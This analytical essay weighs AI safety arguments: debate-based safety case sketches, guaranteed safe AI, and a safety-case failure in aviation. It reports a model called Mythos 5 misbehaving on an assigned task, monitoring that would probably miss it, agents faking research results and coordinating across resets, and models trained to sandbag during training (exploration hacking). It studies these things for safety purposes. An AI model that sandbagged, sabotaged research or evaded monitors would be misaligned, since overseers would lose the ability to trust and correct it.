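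Matolcsi's plan depends on observers noticing misbehaviour, and the evidence from the replays is mixed. Mythos 5 often showed better judgment when asked directly than it did in its actions, so a fresh copy whose only job was to answer such questions might have objected. The longer the model worked, the more likely it was to call the maintainer simulated, which is also a good reason to use fresh observers. But given only the original evidence, a fresh copy might have made the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues add that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified.

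These results should lower a reader's confidence in step 6, and in step 3 for models like Mythos 5, but not below 10% for either step. The models did a bad thing in pursuit of an assigned task, and people found out, studied it, and could train the next model differently. That is roughly the trial and error Matolcsi imagines, though it is all still happening Before.

### Who has to prove what?

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable standard for believing a forecast above 90%. A person can also doubt the forecast without having an alignment plan. Lawfare's review describes the forecast as unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

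But refuting the forecast doesn't make building a superintelligence safe. *The statement “IABIED” is true*, an essay defending the book's title, points out that when the stakes are this high, a non-negligible chance of doom is enough to justify extraordinary precautions, even if it is well below 99%. If Matolcsi's argument persuaded someone to lower a forecast from 95% to 80%, the case for precautions would be almost as strong as before. A critic of a ban would do better to argue that it wouldn't work, or that it would do more harm than it prevented.

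The essay's author also thinks the claim in the book's title would hold even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because so many different problems need solving at once. A commenter who largely believes the claim replied that it would be in serious doubt if even half of the arguments failed. The commenter is surely closer to the truth, because many of a book's arguments support the same few steps, and a step with no good arguments left gives no reason to expect disaster.

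A 1% chance of finding a safe method could justify spending billions of dollars on research, because a failed project loses only the money. Researchers could also investigate some of the questions about Matolcsi's collective cheaply now. For example, they could put a few hundred copies of a current model in a long conversation, add fresh copies at intervals, and see whether the fresh copies correct any erratic behavior in the others or pick it up themselves.

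Running the full collective should require better odds than refuting the forecast does. A plan with an 18% chance of working would refute the forecast but still have an 82% chance of failing, perhaps by killing everyone. Even Yudkowsky's desperate standard in *AGI Ruin*, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, would probably rule out such a plan. A developer who was justifiably 99% sure of a plan would still be accepting a 1% chance of killing about 8 billion people, or 80 million deaths on average.

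## What makes a sketch stronger evidence?

Before an operator can start up a British nuclear reactor, engineers have to write a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a single main claim, such as "this reactor is safe to run at full power". The engineers divide it into smaller claims, and keep dividing until each one is supported by specific evidence, such as a test result, a calculation or a proof.

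In a *safety case sketch*, some of that evidence doesn't exist yet, but the writer still works out the tree of claims and describes the evidence each one would need. This gives critics much more to examine than a one-page plan does, because they can attack a single claim or notice that nothing supports it.

### A sketch with blank boxes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company keeps it in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends it a question. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, long enough to replace a week or two of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

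The top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause an unacceptable outcome, where "honest" means that its answers are correct. It depends on four others:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game so well that neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both sides play that well, wrong answers are rare.
3. Wrong answers stay rare in use, because the company keeps putting the agent's work through debates and retraining it on the results.
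4. At that error rate, the agent can't do unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotage requires ten bad ones. If bad actions occur at random, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in 9 million when 0.1% of actions are bad, and 54% when 1% are bad.

But the errors may not be random. An agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth also has an error rate of 0.1%, and its sabotage succeeds once in every ten runs. UK AISI's research agenda also warns that standard theory treats failures as random, while a capable model might act strategically. Buhl and colleagues would check each paper in several debates and discard it if it failed any. They acknowledge that the agent might coordinate its behaviour across runs despite the resets.

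They are just as frank about missing evidence. They think the main danger in training is that the model will deliberately hold back, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box blank. They also leave it blank for the claim that the arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

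### Progress on the open problems

Buhl and colleagues list five areas for further research: better debate rules, experiments, models that hold back in training, high-stakes uses, and the step from honesty to alignment.

The debate rules have improved most. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before its inventors had published it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues supplied the theorem a month later. Li and colleagues say their newer protocol should be easier for models to learn. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a future protocol might not need stability, but Li and colleagues' lower bound makes that unlikely without further assumptions about human judgment.

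Experiments have given mixed support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairs of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues describe their study as a test of only a narrow prerequisite for the safety case.

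Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate itself, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With the smallest, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. They don't think this refutes the theory, but they think the problem is more fundamental than model size. Their debates were short and their computing power limited, so the experiment can't show whether they're right.

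Human judges remain a serious problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick might do less. But training would also select for tricks that work, so these may be a fair guide to what a trained debater would do.

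In *exploration hacking*, a model holds back in training by avoiding some actions that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, deliberately trained models to do this. The models resisted further training in biosecurity and AI research while performing normally on related tasks. Monitors could detect this behavior, and training on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities. These results are encouraging for simple cases, but Buhl and colleagues need evidence that a model isn't holding back in some way that nobody trained into it.

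There has been less progress in the last two areas. The sketch covers only settings where serious harm takes many errors, and Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous systems will meet that condition. They hope safer systems could do the alignment research for the most dangerous ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes such a programme, in which each generation of AI helps to produce the evidence that the next isn't scheming. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, there would be an 18% chance of at least one mistake in ten generations. On honesty, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can behave honestly and still disclose information it shouldn't.

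### Three doubts about a smoke alarm

The sketch also includes *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose basing confidence in a safety case on how well its writers have eliminated such doubts.

Take the claim that a smoke alarm will wake a sleeping family if there is a fire. The evidence is that it made a noise when somebody pressed the test button last month. There are at least three reasons for doubt:

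1. *The claim may be false.* The battery could have died since the test. A new battery deals with this.
2. *The evidence may be wrong.* The noise could have come from the alarm downstairs. Someone can disconnect that one and press the button again.
3. *The conclusion may not follow.* The button might test the siren but not the smoke sensor. Releasing some smoke under the alarm would settle it.

Pressing the button 50 more times would not resolve the third doubt. Eliminating two of the three doubts also doesn't make the claim 67% likely to be true, because the remaining one could be enough to defeat it. The list may also omit other doubts, such as whether the family would sleep through the noise.

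Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters, or reasons an argument might fail, a central part of their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Engineers look for defeaters in their own argument and record them along with their answers. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) presents this as a response to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

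Some doubts will remain however hard the engineers work. Bloomfield and Rushby allow them to accept a remaining risk, as long as they do so deliberately and write it down. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to advanced AI. If people investigate a doubt and find it justified, they mark the affected claim as unsupported. By that standard, Buhl and colleagues' claim that the model isn't holding back is unsupported today. The top claim is also unsupported, because the argument needs all of its parts.

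### "Safe anyway"

A safety case can have the right format and still be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, investigates what went wrong.

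*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his findings. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but "it missed the key dangers". Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they started from the conclusion that the safety case was supposed to test.

Thirty safe years are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a certain kind of fire has a 3% chance of happening each year, there is a 40% chance of going 30 years without one. The risk may also rise as an aircraft ages. Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the neglect of ageing among the failings, and said such documents had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

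Feakins and colleagues worry that the same thing could happen to AI safety cases. They complain that AI researchers mostly argue about whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers build a safety case from the start of development. People trust an aircraft engine largely because of its designers' decisions, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Starting the safety case early is good advice, but AI developers will find it harder to follow because they don't design a model's behaviour part by part.

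A sketch can also mislead readers about how much work remains, because an empty box in a neat diagram can look like a small task even if filling it would take a scientific breakthrough.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system could affect its surroundings;
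- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a comparable guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Suppose an automatic pump gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 4. If each dose lowers blood sugar by exactly 2 in the world model, the verifier can approve three doses for a patient at 10.

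The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a dose actually lowers this patient's blood sugar by 4, three doses could kill her even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needn't be "complete". The detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, and designers can allow for more possible effects than will occur. In the example, the designers could assume a dose lowers blood sugar by anything from 1 to 4. The verifier would then approve only one dose, which is safe throughout that range but might leave the patient at 9.

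This is a good reply for an insulin pump, but a much weaker one for an AI system that can talk to people, write software and design machines. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Even for the pump, a wide range for a dose's strength doesn't help if the designers forgot that exercise also lowers blood sugar. For a superintelligence, the model would have to cover plans no person could think of, and the specification would have to define harm for all of them, so having both would mean having already solved most of the alignment problem.

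Recent progress has improved the verifier most, because AI systems can now write long proofs that Lean can check. But Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks.

World models are further behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model in a form people can verify. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error from simplifying the agent's environment. Designers could use such a measurement to set a safety margin, at least in environments like the ones tested. But this is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built such a model for an AI system that can act without restriction in the real world.

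*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or feedback. Planning can be especially troublesome because it selects plans with high scores. Suppose a world model correctly rejects 99.9% of dangerous plans but rates the other 0.1% as excellent. A search that includes 100,000 dangerous plans will find about 100 that look excellent. Yu's conclusion strengthens the objection, because even a world model with an impressive record could be the weak point.

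### Six tests for a sketch

A reader can ask six questions about any sketch.

1. *Has the author labelled the gaps?* Labelling a gap doesn't make a plan more likely to work, but it helps other people test it. Guan and Hou noticed that Buhl and colleagues had suggested training models through debate without trying it, so they tried it.
2. *Can people check the assumptions separately?* Nobody needs a superintelligence to find out whether jargon sways a judge. If a plan can only be tested as a whole, its first real test may be the dangerous one.
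3. *Have independent critics had enough time, and a reason to try?* A year may be too short, as the NIST competition showed.
4. *Are the margins large?* A plan should still work if its estimates are badly wrong, as in exploratory engineering. The sabotage example fails this test, because an error rate ten times higher raised the risk from one in 9 million to more than half.
5. *Has anyone run a small version?* The best trials include a system that someone has deliberately made misbehave, like Jang and colleagues' models.
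6. *Does any component restate the original problem?* A plan that starts with a trustworthy AI still has to explain where that AI comes from.

| Test | Debate safety case sketch | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled gaps | Yes, including blank evidence boxes | Partly: separate components, but no complete list of the effects to model |
| Separate checks | Mostly, though nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking | Yes for proofs; hard for an open-ended world model |
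| Independent critics | Some, over about 18 months | Some, but there is no full design to attack |
| Large margins | Unknown: nobody has measured the error rate of the whole system | Possible for narrow tasks, at some cost in usefulness |
| Small version | Parts only, with mixed results | Narrow systems only |
| No restated problem | Mostly passes | Passes for narrow tasks; probably fails for a superintelligence |

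The last row depends on how much an exploration guarantee would show. Evidence that a model isn't holding back in training comes close to evidence that it isn't scheming, which is much of what people want to know. Buhl and colleagues argue that ruling out holding back is easier than ruling out scheming, because researchers can define it as the model not giving up reward on a clear objective. Researchers would still need a trustworthy reward, so the guarantee wouldn't solve the whole problem.

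One bad component can ruin a plan that passes the other five tests, so the results shouldn't be added up into a score. Some of the unknowns in the table are easy to investigate. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then letting it learn alongside the prover. If that worked, researchers could measure the error rate of a complete small system, then make the judge worse and see how quickly the errors increased.
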